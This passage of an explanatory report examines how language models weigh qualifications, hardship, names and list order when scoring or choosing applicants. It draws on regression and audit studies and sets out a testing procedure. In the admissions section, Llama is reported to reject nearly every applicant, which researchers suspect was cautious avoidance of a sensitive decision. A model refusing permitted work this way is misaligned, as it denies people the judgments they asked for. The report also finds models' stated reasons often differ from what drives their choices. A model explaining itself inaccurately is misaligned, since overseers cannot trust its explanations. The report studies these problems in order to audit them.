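R-squared also depends on which applicants the researchers invented. A third of the profiles had less than the required five years of experience, and the published weights imply that experience alone produced roughly two-thirds of the variation. In a pool where everyone met the requirement, that variation would disappear, and R-squared would fall to about 0.7 if the errors stayed the same size.

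A good fit also doesn't show how the model arrives at its scores. A weighted sum can reproduce the scores of a process that works quite differently, and Hoffmann and colleagues use it only as a summary. A good fit doesn't show that the weights are sensible, either. If a model scored people only by the length of their surnames, an equation that included surname length would have an R-squared of 1.

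### Different weights for different groups

Names had almost no effect on the average score. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested whether the other weights depended on the name. They added a term for the group and one for each combination of group and attribute. If δ is the weight of a mismatch for the reference group and λ is the coefficient for the combination of group and mismatch, the weight for the other group is δ + λ.

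An Arabic-named man who matched the project in every respect scored 0.026 points lower than the same profile with a European man's name. But the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for Arabic-named men, so one who fell short only on experience scored 0.045 points higher than his European-named counterpart. The penalty for having no past projects was 0.068 points larger for them, so one who lacked only past projects scored 0.094 points lower. Differences like these cancel out over the whole set of profiles, so the average difference is close to zero.

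The model was stricter with women about experience in the client's industry and about low daily rates, and more lenient about high rates, missing experience and a bachelor's degree. It penalized missing experience more when the client was a large company, and gave more weight to skills and reputation when the work was remote.

The differences are too small to support Hoffmann and colleagues' description of them as fundamentally different criteria for different groups. The largest difference for Arabic names, 0.071, is about 3% of the penalty it modifies, and with 172,800 pairs even tiny differences become statistically significant. These differences could still decide between two otherwise tied applicants. An employer who compares only the average scores of two groups would miss even a large effect of this kind.

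### The weights change with the job and the question

The researchers repeated the experiment with writers of search-optimized web content. R-squared was 0.865 and most of the pattern held, but skill matching counted for much more, and women's names now had a significant penalty on average. So an employer cannot assume that weights measured for one job apply to another.

In a test described in an appendix, the model ranked three random profiles at a time instead of scoring each one alone. Skill matching became by far the most important attribute, while experience and reputation lost much of their importance. Names, education and the prestige of past employers became more important. This may be because small differences affect the ranking when the model must separate similar people.

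This result is less secure than the main one, and Hoffmann and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. They report each weight as a share of the total weight, so when the share for experience falls, the other shares rise even if the underlying effects have not changed. The prompt they print for the ranking task is a copy of the scoring prompt, so it is unclear what they asked.

### Whether one set of weights can describe a model

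If a model weighs qualifications differently when scoring candidates than when ranking them, it may have no single set of weights for those qualifications. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related assumption by comparing two ways of asking about the same preference. The experiment concerned flights, apartments and hotels, but the same reasoning applies to hiring.

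They gave a model a description of a person's tastes and asked two kinds of question. One was the most that the person would pay for an item. The other named two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. If the person values item x at U(x) and pays p for it, the gain is U(x) − p. The second answer, r, should therefore equal the difference between two gains:

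r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p],

where y is the second item and q its price. Suppose a model answers that someone would pay $1,600 for an apartment listed at $1,400, and $2,500 for one listed at $2,200. The gains are $200 and $300, so the second apartment could cost $100 more before the person became indifferent. If the model answers $250 when asked directly, the two answers cannot come from the same set of values.

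Ford and colleagues put 300 questions to each of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and repeated each question 15 times to average out random variation. Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance would explain in 41.7% to 87.5% of 48 comparisons, and implied opposite choices in one to six. The set of values that came closest to all of a model's answers had a typical error of 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels.

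The test allowed each item to have any value rather than assuming a weighted sum, so adding more attributes or interactions to the equation would not have fixed the poor fit. People also answer such questions inconsistently, but the experiment had no human group, so it does not show whether models are less consistent than people.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found more favorable results when twelve models chose between investment portfolios with different returns and risks. The models ranked the portfolios consistently, almost never preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and their preferences shifted smoothly as return and risk gradually changed. But changing the order of the portfolios, or adding a third that was plainly worse, affected how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. This changed the model's choice only when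 those two were nearly equal.

The two findings are compatible. A model's ranking of options can be fairly stable even when the gaps between them are not, and a trade-off rate depends on the size of those gaps. An employer therefore has to measure the weights separately for each answer format, and should expect the direction of each effect to be more reliable than its exact size.

### When one attribute decides everything

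Measuring a trade-off rate also assumes that the model makes trade-offs. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found several models that did not in one test. The study had models choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. This isn't a hiring decision either, but both involve a scarce resource and candidates who may be stronger on some attributes and weaker on others.

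The researchers asked the models to choose between two patients at a time. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This gave eight patients and 28 possible pairs, and the researchers compared the models' choices with those of 289 people. Two versions of DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or cancer. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. People also generally put age before drinking, but they sometimes passed over a younger patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. Most of the models agreed with the majority of people when two patients differed only in age or only in drinking, and the disagreement appeared when the attributes conflicted.

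A regression can hide this behavior. If age has a weight of 4, drinking 2 and health 1, the sum always favors the younger patient, because 2 + 1 is less than 4. The equation would fit the choices perfectly and produce a trade-off rate of 2 between age and drinking, even though drinking less never made up for being older. In the freelancer experiment, missing experience has the largest penalty, 2.25 points, but smaller penalties can together outweigh it. A distant skill, no past projects and a mismatch over remote work add up to 2.4 points.

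Testing whether a model lets one attribute override all others requires pairs in which that attribute slightly favors one applicant and everything else strongly favors the other. For a job, one applicant might have five years' experience, and the other four and a half but be better in every other way. Widely separated values are not enough. For example, a test that compares only patients aged 30 and 70 cannot show whether a model would still choose the younger patient if the gap were two years.

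### The weights a model states

Asking the model which qualification mattered most would be much quicker than running a factorial design. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how far such answers can be trusted. They had GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as safety.

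For choices between two options, the regression predicts a probability instead of a score. If p is the probability of choosing option A, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β(f)·d(f),

where β₀ captures any general leaning toward A, d(f) is A's level on attribute f minus B's level, and β(f) is the weight of that attribute. Each product β(f)·d(f) is the attribute's contribution to the choice. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.9, and A is one level better on efficacy but two levels worse on safety. The contributions are +1.2 and −1.8, so B is the likelier choice and safety is the main reason for it.

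Freedman and Toni fitted the weights on 400 problems, and the weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on 100 new ones. The attribute a model named as most important matched the one with the largest contribution only 61.0% of the time. This match rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without extended reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with extended reasoning.

Some of the mismatches are harmless because two attributes contributed almost equally, so either answer is acceptable. Under a slightly different definition of the main attribute, the mismatch rate was 42.0% in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest and 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

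The researchers took 314 cases in which the attribute with the largest fitted contribution differed from the one the model had named, and deleted one attribute at a time from the description. The fitted weights were the better guide to the model's choices, though an imperfect one. Deleting the attribute with the largest fitted contribution changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while deleting the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%.

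A recruiter who reads "rejected mainly for lack of experience" in a model's explanation should not assume that this was the actual reason. If the reason matters, the recruiter can change only the candidate's experience and run the application again to see whether the decision changes.

### Comparing a model's weights with people's

Hoffmann and colleagues explain how recruiters could judge the same freelancer profiles, but they have not yet run that comparison. To encourage honest answers, they would tell the recruiters that the profiles are invented but that the real recommendations they receive afterward will depend on their answers.

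Weeber and colleagues compared models with members of the public rather than recruiters. They had 548 American adults each rate eight job applicants from 1 (not at all likely to hire) to 5 (certain to hire). The applicants varied in education, occupation, gender, race and political registration, in 192 combinations. Eleven open models then rated the same descriptions.

People added 1.09 points for a college degree, and the six models trained to follow instructions added between 0.78 (Qwen3-32B) and 1.82 (Llama 3.1 8B). Some raters use more of the scale than others, so it is fairer to compare trade-off rates, which express one weight as a share of another. People took off 0.11 points for being a registered Republican instead of an independent, about a tenth of their weight for a degree. Qwen3-8B took off 0.55, or 45% of its weight for a degree, while Qwen3-32B added 0.09. An employer who switched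 between these two Qwen models could change how the tool treats applicants' politics without noticing. The models are small and fairly old, and few real applications state a party.

To compare whole sets of weights, Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, used cosine similarity. If a and b are two lists of weights for the same attributes, it is

cos = Σ a(k)·b(k) / (√Σ a(k)² · √Σ b(k)²).

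The similarity score is 1 when the two sets of weights are in the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. On 1,000 rulings about fair trials from the European Court of Human Rights, ten models had similarity scores with the court from −0.21 to 0.84. Neither a model's price nor its results on general benchmarks predicted its score, so an organization that wants a model with weights like its own has to measure the model's weights.

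### Why a measured weight is not a standard

Gemini scored freelancers with no history on the platform 1.2 points lower. This penalty may be reasonable, since clients have little else to go on when they hire a stranger online, but it may also keep out good newcomers, who can't build a history without a first project. The regression measures the size of the penalty but can't show whether it is justified. Evidence on whether newcomers do worse work would help, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk to accept to give people a first chance.

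Agreement with human judges also doesn't show that a model's weights are right. The Americans in the survey marked applicants down for their political party, and few employers would want to copy that.

An organization's own past decisions can be an even worse guide. Weller and Barkett also fitted weights to the decisions in a well-known set of German consumer credit records. Borrowers' sex and marital status had a relative weight of 0.16 and being a foreign worker 0.13, about as much as legitimate considerations such as property (0.16) and length of employment (0.17). Five language models gave both less weight, averaging 0.08 for sex and marital status and 0.11 for being a foreign worker.

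The researchers then told the models how the past decisions had weighed each attribute. The models' weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and on the length of the loan from 0.06 to 0.18, both closer to past practice. Their weight on sex and marital status stayed about the same, and for four of the five models the weight on foreign-worker status fell. The models may have learned in training to disregard such attributes, or they may be bad at following a list of weights. They matched the past decisions only 44% to 54% of the time, on a set where guessing would get half right. A lender who judged the models only by how closely they matched its old decisions would have counted the lower weight on sex and foreign-worker status as an error.

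## How models weigh grades against disadvantage in admissions

A college that uses holistic review has to decide how far hardship should make up for a weaker record. Suppose one applicant scored 1250 on the SAT and has parents who never went to college, while another scored 1400 and has two parents with degrees. A formula based on test scores ranks the second applicant higher. Someone who reads the whole file may not, because the first applicant probably had less help.

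*'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2025) summarizes the College Board's guidelines on such cases. Under these guidelines, reviewers should consider both how well an applicant would do at the college and what the applicant would add for other students. The guidelines call for flexible, individual judgment, so they set no rate for trading grades against hardship.

Colleges publish rough ratings of what matters to them in admissions. For 2021–22, 16 of the 20 highly selective colleges in Nghiem and colleagues' sample rated grades "very important". Nineteen rated first-generation status (being among the first in the family to attend college) as "considered", the third of four levels, and Amherst rated it "important". Socioeconomic status has probably become a more pressing question since 2023, when the US Supreme Court restricted the use of race in admissions.

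This kind of discretion has a bad history. *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (Lira, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) describes how Columbia University began to require a personal essay about a century ago, after selection by test scores had raised the share of Jewish students. Admissions officers read the essays for "good character" and didn't have to explain or even disclose their judgments, which arguably allowed Columbia and similar colleges to reject qualified Jewish applicants.

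### Scoring character before ChatGPT

Lira and colleagues tried to make judgments of character more transparent by splitting them into parts. They used 309,594 applications from 2008–09, each with an essay of up to 150 words about an activity or a job. Research assistants and 36 admissions officers read 3,131 of the essays and marked which of seven qualities each showed: concern for others, leadership, teamwork, learning, perseverance, enjoyment of the activity and pursuit of a goal. The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to predict the marks for each quality separately.

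The admissions officers often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.60 on concern for others and 0.15 on pursuit of a goal. On average, two officers' marks correlated at 0.28, while the model's scores correlated with an officer's marks at 0.60.

In the remaining 306,463 essays, the scores differed between demographic groups by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for standardized tests. A college that used these scores could therefore decide separately how much credit to give for hardship.

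The scores were only weakly related to later success. Given one student who graduated within six years and one who did not, the seven scores together identified the graduate 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The model also scored the sentence "I donated heroin to the children's shelter" very high on concern for others. Lira and colleagues recommend using such scores to support human judgment, not to replace it.

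### Five million decisions about invented applicants

A general-purpose model that answers "admit" or "reject" makes the whole judgment at once, including how much weight to give hardship. Nghiem and colleagues tested how four such models made this judgment.

The researchers first invented 30,000 applicants. They gave each one a random place in the US income distribution, then generated the rest of the profile to match patterns reported by the College Board and the Common App, a shared application system for US colleges. They aimed for a correlation of about 0.4 between household income and SAT scores, and 0.15 between income group and grades. Richer applicants were also more likely to have awards and leadership roles.

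Each profile had nine entries. Five described performance: grade average, SAT score, and the numbers of activities, leadership roles and awards. The other four were indirect signs of socioeconomic status: ZIP code, public or private high school, first-generation status, and eligibility for an application fee waiver, which depends mainly on income. The researchers combined each set into an index and divided the applicants into fifths on each index.

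They then chose 60 US colleges in three tiers of 20, with acceptance rates under 15%, from 15% to 30%, and from 30% to 50%. The models were Gemma 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, all small and open. They told each model to act as a member of the college's admissions committee, and each judged 10,000 profiles per college without giving reasons. One version of the prompt gave only the tier's range of acceptance rates, and the other gave the college's exact rate. Across both versions, the four models made 4.8 million decisions.

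For a tenth of the profiles, the models also had to write up to five sentences of explanation before deciding, which added about 240,000 decisions. Nghiem and colleagues propose this method as a general audit, in which an organization names the attribute it is worried about, collects decisions without explanations and then with them, and compares both the outcomes and the explanations.

### How much hardship made up for

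Because the answers were yes or no, the researchers estimated the weights as odds ratios. If p is the probability of admission, the odds are p / (1 − p). An odds ratio is the number by which an attribute multiplies those odds when the other attributes in the equation stay fixed. For example, an applicant with a 20% chance has odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. An attribute with an odds ratio of 2.73 raises those odds to 0.68, a chance of 41%, so the applicant becomes about twice as likely to be admitted, not 2.73 times.

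The table shows the results without written reasons and without the exact acceptance rate. It omits Llama, which rejected nearly everyone.

| Model | One fifth higher in performance | Fee waiver | First-generation status | Performance steps that both markers make up for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2.73 | 2.25 | 1.89 | 1.4 |
| Mistral | 2.94 | 2.04 | 5.75 | 2.3 |
| Qwen | 2.45 | 1.86 | 10.30 | 3.3 |

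The last column is a trade-off rate, calculated from the logarithms of the published odds ratios because odds ratios multiply. Gemma's rate is (ln 2.25 + ln 1.89) / ln 2.73 ≈ 1.4. With Qwen, a first-generation applicant with a fee waiver had better odds than an applicant three performance fifths higher who had neither marker. Performance still had the largest effect over its whole range, since the four steps from the lowest fifth to the highest multiply Qwen's odds by 2.45⁴ ≈ 36, while the two hardship markers together multiply them by 19.

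In their text, Nghiem and colleagues give wider ranges, from 2.45 to 3.83 for a performance step and from 1.86 to 5.87 for a fee waiver. The upper figures do not appear in their regression tables, where the highest values in any condition are 2.94 for a performance step and 4.15 for a fee waiver.

The less direct signs of background had little effect, and they slightly favored better-off applicants. Each step up in neighborhood income multiplied the odds by 1.03 to 1.08, and applicants from public schools did slightly worse than those from private ones. So the models favored applicants with an explicit label of hardship rather than poorer applicants in general. This may be partly because the prompt told the models not to infer anything the profile left unstated, which would rule out inferring income from a ZIP code.

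At the most selective colleges, Qwen admitted 7% of top-fifth performers from the most advantaged backgrounds, but 23% of middling performers from the least advantaged. Mistral admitted more of the advantaged top performers than of the disadvantaged middling ones (73% to 61%), as did Gemma (39% to 20%). All three models admitted top performers more often if they were disadvantaged.

These estimates separate the effects of hardship and performance less well than a factorial design would, because the two are correlated in the profiles and the equation controls for performance only in fifths. Two applicants in the same fifth can have quite different SAT scores. But this is unlikely to explain the large odds ratios, because neither hardship marker correlates with any performance entry by more than 0.12.

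### What changed when the prompt changed

The next table gives the share of applicants admitted to the least selective tier, where the real acceptance rates were 30% to 50%.

| Model | Only the range stated | Exact rate stated | Range stated, reasons required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 74.2% | 33.3% | 64.3% |
| Mistral | 81.7% | 77.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen | 39.1% | 45.9% | 42.4% |
| Llama | 2.4% | 0.5% | 41.3% |

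Gemma admitted less than half as many applicants once it had the exact rate, although the first prompt already contained the range. It also gave hardship more weight. The odds ratio rose from 2.25 to 4.15 for a fee waiver and from 1.89 to 3.12 for first-generation status. Together, the two offset 2.5 steps in performance, up from 1.4. With Qwen, both odds ratios fell. Adding one figure to a prompt may therefore change how a model weighs grades against hardship, as well as how many applicants it admits.

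Llama rejected nearly every applicant when it didn't have to give reasons. When it did, it admitted 7.2% of applicants to the most selective tier of colleges, 20.1% to the middle tier and 41.3% to the least selective, roughly matching the colleges' real rates. Nghiem and colleagues suspect that the blanket rejections were a cautious way of avoiding a sensitive decision. An audit of only the decisions made without reasons would have found almost no gap between rich and poor applicants, because Llama admitted hardly any of either.

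The match with real acceptance rates is only a rough check. The models judged each applicant alone, with no limit on places, and the applicants were invented rather than drawn from those colleges' real applicants.

### Whether written reasons strengthen the preference

Nghiem and colleagues write in their abstract that asking for reasons amplifies the preference for disadvantaged applicants. But later in the paper they use a different measure and report that asking for reasons generally reduces the odds ratios for hardship.

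The abstract's claim is consistent with the cases where a model changed its decision on the same applicant when it was required to explain that decision. These reversals were more common for disadvantaged applicants, especially from "reject" to "admit". Except with Gemma, changes from "admit" to "reject" tended to be more common for more advantaged applicants.

A group can gain more from such reversals even as its odds ratio falls, because reversals count the people whose results change, while the odds ratio measures the relative gap between similar applicants within one mode. Suppose that without reasons a model admits 40% of disadvantaged applicants and 10% of advantaged ones. The odds of admission are 0.67 and 0.11, so the odds ratio is 6. With reasons, the model admits 55% and 20%. The disadvantaged group has gained 15 percentage points and the advantaged group 10, but the odds are now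 1.22 and 0.25, and the odds ratio has fallen to 4.9.

The published odds ratios also fell less consistently than the paper's summary suggests:

| Model | Fee waiver, without → with reasons | First-generation status | One performance step | Steps that both markers make up for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2.25 → 3.67 | 1.89 → 1.38 | 2.73 → 2.74 | 1.4 → 1.6 |
| Mistral | 2.04 → 1.70 | 5.75 → 3.54 | 2.94 → 1.58 | 2.3 → 3.9 |
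| Qwen | 1.86 → 2.10 | 10.30 → 7.22 | 2.45 → 2.08 | 3.3 → 3.7 |

First-generation status lost influence in all three models, but the fee waiver gained influence in two. Performance also lost influence in Mistral and Qwen. If a model's decisions become less predictable, all its odds ratios move toward 1, even if it still weighs the attributes in the same proportions. The trade-off rate avoids this problem, and it rose in every model. Hardship therefore counted for more relative to performance when the models gave reasons, which supports the abstract. The rise for Gemma is small, and the trade-off rates have no error margins.

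Nghiem and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini label 60,000 of the models' explanations for their decisions. About 34% used hardship to justify admission despite a weak record. Among the lowest-performing fifth of applicants whom Qwen admitted, the figure was 82%. These labels describe only the models' stated reasons, which are often not the ones that best predict their choices.

### Credit for hardship or a penalty for its absence

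These results can be read as showing that the models behaved roughly as holistic reviewers are meant to. They responded strongly to academic performance and gave extra credit to people who had probably achieved it with less support. Nghiem and colleagues see some of this too, but conclude that the models often applied the hardship markers too rigidly and turned down strong applicants who had none. They warn against describing the models as either tools for equity or biased against the rich.

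Some explanations treated the absence of hardship as a fault. About 46% of the explanations for applicants who were not first-generation students counted that status against them. Llama rejected one such applicant to Amherst partly because a private school and college-educated parents might indicate "a level of privilege that is not aligned with Amherst's values". The applicant's SAT score of only 1139 may also have contributed to the rejection.

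The experiment can't show whether the model gives credit for hardship, penalizes its absence, or does both, because every profile stated "yes" or "no" for both markers. Distinguishing these would take a third version of each profile that leaves the entry out. The model is giving credit if "yes" raises the admission rate above that of the blank version, and penalizing if "no" lowers it.

If a college has a fixed number of places and ranks applicants by score, and everyone has answered the question, adding five points for hardship produces the same list as deducting five points from everyone else. The distinction then matters less than whether the gap is the right size.

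Qwen's gap looks too large by the colleges' own ratings. Few colleges that rate first-generation status as merely "considered" would want it to outweigh two fifths in performance. But the ratings are rough categories, and a college would have to set its own trade-off rate before it could say that a model had missed it.

If a college wants to admit the students most likely to succeed, their later results can help it judge whether to give credit for disadvantage. Supporters of credit often argue that a 1250 earned under hardship shows more ability than a 1250 earned with a tutor, in which case disadvantaged students should do better in college than others with the same score. In Lira and colleagues' data, they did worse. With test scores, activities and other background factors held fixed, students with one college-educated parent had 1.20 times the odds of graduating within six years, and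 students with two had 1.34 times the odds, compared with students who had none.

This counts against the idea that test scores understate the graduation chances of first-generation students, but it doesn't show that these students have less ability. Students also drop out because they can't pay or lack support, problems that a college can partly fix. The data come from students who applied in 2008–09.

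A college may also want to admit the people whose lives a degree would change most. Nghiem and colleagues cite estimates that Americans from the poorest fifth of families have a 45% chance of staying in that fifth if they don't get a degree, and that a degree quadruples their odds of reaching the richest fifth. A college with that aim could reasonably accept a somewhat lower graduation rate.

### What tests of newer models cover

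The four models date from 2024 and have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The researchers also compressed them to save memory. The models' trade-off rates probably don't apply to the much larger models a college would use in late 2026, especially since the four differed so much from each other. No published test of current models appears to vary grades and hardship together, although several nearly do.

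Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, decide on 1,500 synthetic admissions files with academic records and personal statements. They were looking for factors that changed decisions without appearing in the models' stated reasons, so they discarded any factor the models cited more than 30% of the time. The older models mentioned first-generation status in 67% of their explanations. If newer models mention hardship as often, this method would discard it no matter how much it affected their decisions.

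*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and three older models on graduate admissions. It varied candidates' names, institutions and journals while keeping their credentials the same, but it didn't vary hardship. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and five other models as school counselors advising students, so the models had no places to allocate.

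Applicants can also describe hardship in essays, which Nghiem and colleagues' profiles did not include. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 real applications to an American master's program in public policy. They had a language model score the essays on seven criteria, including clarity, leadership and commitment to public service, and weighted the criteria to match ratings by five admissions officers. The combined score correlated with the officers' ratings at 0.70. Hardship was not one of the criteria, so the result shows how closely a model can match staff on essay quality but not how it would treat a disadvantaged applicant.

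Some rubrics may reward hardship indirectly. The tool that Aggarwal and colleagues built for Purdue's undergraduate research program gives points for resilience, along with passion and clarity of purpose. An applicant who has overcome poverty may have more to write about resilience.

Essays can also work against disadvantaged applicants. According to *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026), estimated use of language models in college essays rose most among applicants of lower socioeconomic status in 2024. Heavier use was associated with a lower predicted chance of admission, and the drop was larger for these applicants than for better-off ones, even after controlling for academic credentials. A college that gives applicants credit for a fee waiver could therefore cancel out part of that credit when it scores their essays.

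Nghiem and colleagues have published their profiles and code, so a college can repeat the experiment with the model and prompt it plans to use. It should add essays to the profiles and include the version with the hardship entries left blank. If staff might use the tool both with and without written reasons, the college should test it both ways.

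## Testing whether the same applicants get the same result

The weights and admission rates measured so far are averages over many judgments, but a real applicant usually gets only one. An organization therefore needs to know how often that judgment would have been different for reasons unrelated to the applicant. Reliability is easier to test than validity or even-handedness because nobody has to decide who the best applicants are.

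### Four changes, one at a time

The tester needs a fixed set of applications, with plenty of them near the cutoff, where decisions change most easily. The tool judges the whole set once for reference. The tester then runs the set again in four separate tests:

1. Repeat the identical request at least ten times. Any differences come from sampling or from the server's arithmetic.
2. Shuffle the order. Show each pair of applicants both ways round, and each longer list in several random orders.
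3. Reword the instruction in three or four ways that staff agree mean the same thing.
4. Change the comparison group by keeping some applicants and replacing the others in the same request.

For yes-or-no answers, the simplest measure is the share of applicants whose decision changed. For scores, the tester can also calculate the standard deviation of each applicant's scores. For rankings, the tester can use Kendall's tau, explained below.

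Repeating the identical request gives a baseline for the other three tests. Suppose 4% of shortlisting decisions change when the tester repeats the request, and 15% change when the tester also reorders the applicants. Order then accounts for roughly 11 of the 15 percentage points.

A tool that scores applicants one at a time doesn't need to be tested with different comparison groups, but the order of information within an application can still affect the score. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rated candidates singly from lists of good and bad traits. ChatGPT and Claude usually gave the same rating whichever traits came first. When the ratings differed, all three models favored the candidate whose good traits came last, and Gemini did this more often than it gave equal ratings. For résumés, the tester can move whole sections or change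 the layout while keeping every qualification. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) measures the effect by a flip rate, the share of comparisons that reverse after such a change. Two keyword-matching programs had flip rates of 4% and 5%, much lower than the language models', but this was mainly because the altered résumés kept many of the phrases the programs look for.

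### What averaging removes

An applicant's score in one run has three parts:

score = μ + b(k) + e

Here μ is the applicant's long-run average over all positions, b(k) is the effect of appearing in place k, and e is a random error that differs from run to run. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the mean of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n, because positive and negative errors increasingly cancel out as n grows. The position effect b(k) is the same in every run with that order, so averaging more of those runs doesn't remove it.

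Suppose the cutoff is 70, an applicant's long-run score is 71, and single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the applicant falls below the cutoff in 31% of single runs. Averaging four runs lowers the standard deviation to 1 and the rejection rate to 16%. If the applicant always appears in a position that lowers the score by 2 points, however, the scores vary around 69 instead.

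| | One run | Mean of 4 runs | Mean of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rejected, no position effect | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| Rejected, place costs 2 points | 69% | 84% | 98% |

If a model favors applicants because of their position in the prompt, averaging more runs in the same order makes the wrong decision more certain. Averaging also helps little at temperature 0, because the runs are nearly identical and tend to repeat the same errors.

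Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured random and lasting errors in essay scoring by having 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, at temperature 0.7 and on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Random differences between runs had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Consistent differences in strictness between models had a standard deviation of 64 points, and their lasting disagreements about particular essays had one of 59. Averaging three runs cuts the 43 points to 25 but leaves the other two figures unchanged because, like position effects, those errors repeat in every run.

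### When repeats agree but order decides

A tool can easily pass the repeat test and still fail the order test. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) had five models play a professor who could grant a request, such as one for a paywalled article, to only one of two researchers. One researcher was from the Global North (mostly richer countries) and the other from the Global South (mostly poorer ones). Across three runs of a sample of the requests at temperature 0, agreement was 0.76 to 0.95, depending on the model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

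Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.76, which by convention still counts as substantial. Yet in the article scenario it chose the researcher from the Global South 6.5% to 13.9% of the time when that researcher was listed second, and 71.1% to 86.5% of the time when listed first. The ranges cover requesters from undergraduates to professors.

The order of the candidates affected larger models less, but it still changed their choices. Across all scenarios, listing the researcher from the Global South first raised that researcher's median selection rate from 73.5% to 92.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 68.2% to 81.0% for GPT-4o and from 85.0% to 92.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude also declined to choose more often when the researcher from the Global North was listed first (5.7% of requests) than otherwise (1.0%).

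*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) reports the largest test on job applications. It covered 22 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0, and 70 professions with ten job descriptions each. For every description, a model chose between two synthetic CVs for that profession. In 30,690 valid decisions, the models chose the candidate presented first 63.5% of the time. Twenty-one models had a statistically significant preference for the first candidate, while the other, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, favored the second.

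Rozado drew the pairs at random, so first-listed CVs were on average no better than the others, yet the models chose them in 63.5% of pairs. If the models had judged some pairs purely on content and the rest purely on order, order would have decided 27% of all pairs, and the first-listed CV would have won half of the other 73% on content. The CVs were closely matched, so the result is more relevant to choosing between finalists than to a first screen, where applicants differ more.

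An employer can run a simple version of this test by showing the tool every pair in both orders. If the same applicant wins both times, order did not matter. If the winner changes, the tool chose either whoever was listed first both times or whoever was listed second both times. Random variation alone would produce these two outcomes equally often. Suppose the winner changes in 40 of 200 pairs, and the tool chose the first-listed applicant both times in 30 of them and the second-listed in 10. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven in about 2 of 1,000 such tests, so the tool has a position effect.

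### Ties and hidden preferences

A position effect does little harm if it only breaks ties when the model has no preference. It is worse if it overrides a preference the model would otherwise show. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, explain why a test at temperature 0 cannot distinguish these cases.

In their example, a model values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, the first option always wins, so A and B each win once across the two orders, which looks like a tie. If the value of the first option instead varies randomly by up to 0.4 in either direction, as a higher temperature might cause, B wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. Its overall rate of 62.5% reveals the model's preference for B. A tester who always listed A first would see A win 62.5% of the time, and more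 runs would only strengthen the false impression that the model prefers A.

Yin and colleagues therefore repeated their comparisons at temperature 1. They had first tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on choosing a wall color for a child's room, a task with few other known biases. All 12 combinations of model and quality level had looked like ties at temperature 0, but eight showed a significant preference at temperature 1. The results for résumés were similar, and in one case a model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other. At temperature 0, that model would have rejected the résumé it preferred whenever the order was unfavorable.

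The researchers deliberately picked options of similar quality, so order had more influence than it would in an ordinary pool. The models are also small and old. But the method works with any model that lets users change the temperature. A tester can run both orders many times at temperature 1 and treat a pair as tied only if neither applicant wins significantly more often across both orders.

### Which places gain

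Studies differ on whether candidates benefit from being listed earlier or later. In a follow-up report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2026) again found that most models favored the first-listed candidate when being chosen was good for the candidate. Vohra and Ravikiran also found an advantage for the candidate listed first, but all four models that Roy and colleagues tested favored the one listed later.

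According to Yin and colleagues, which position a model favors depends on how good the applicants are. When choosing between two résumés, all three models favored the one listed first at the highest of four quality levels and the one listed second at the two lowest. At the second-highest level, Llama favored the first résumé and the other two models favored the second. When choosing among three résumés, GPT-4o-mini preferred the middle one at three of the four levels.

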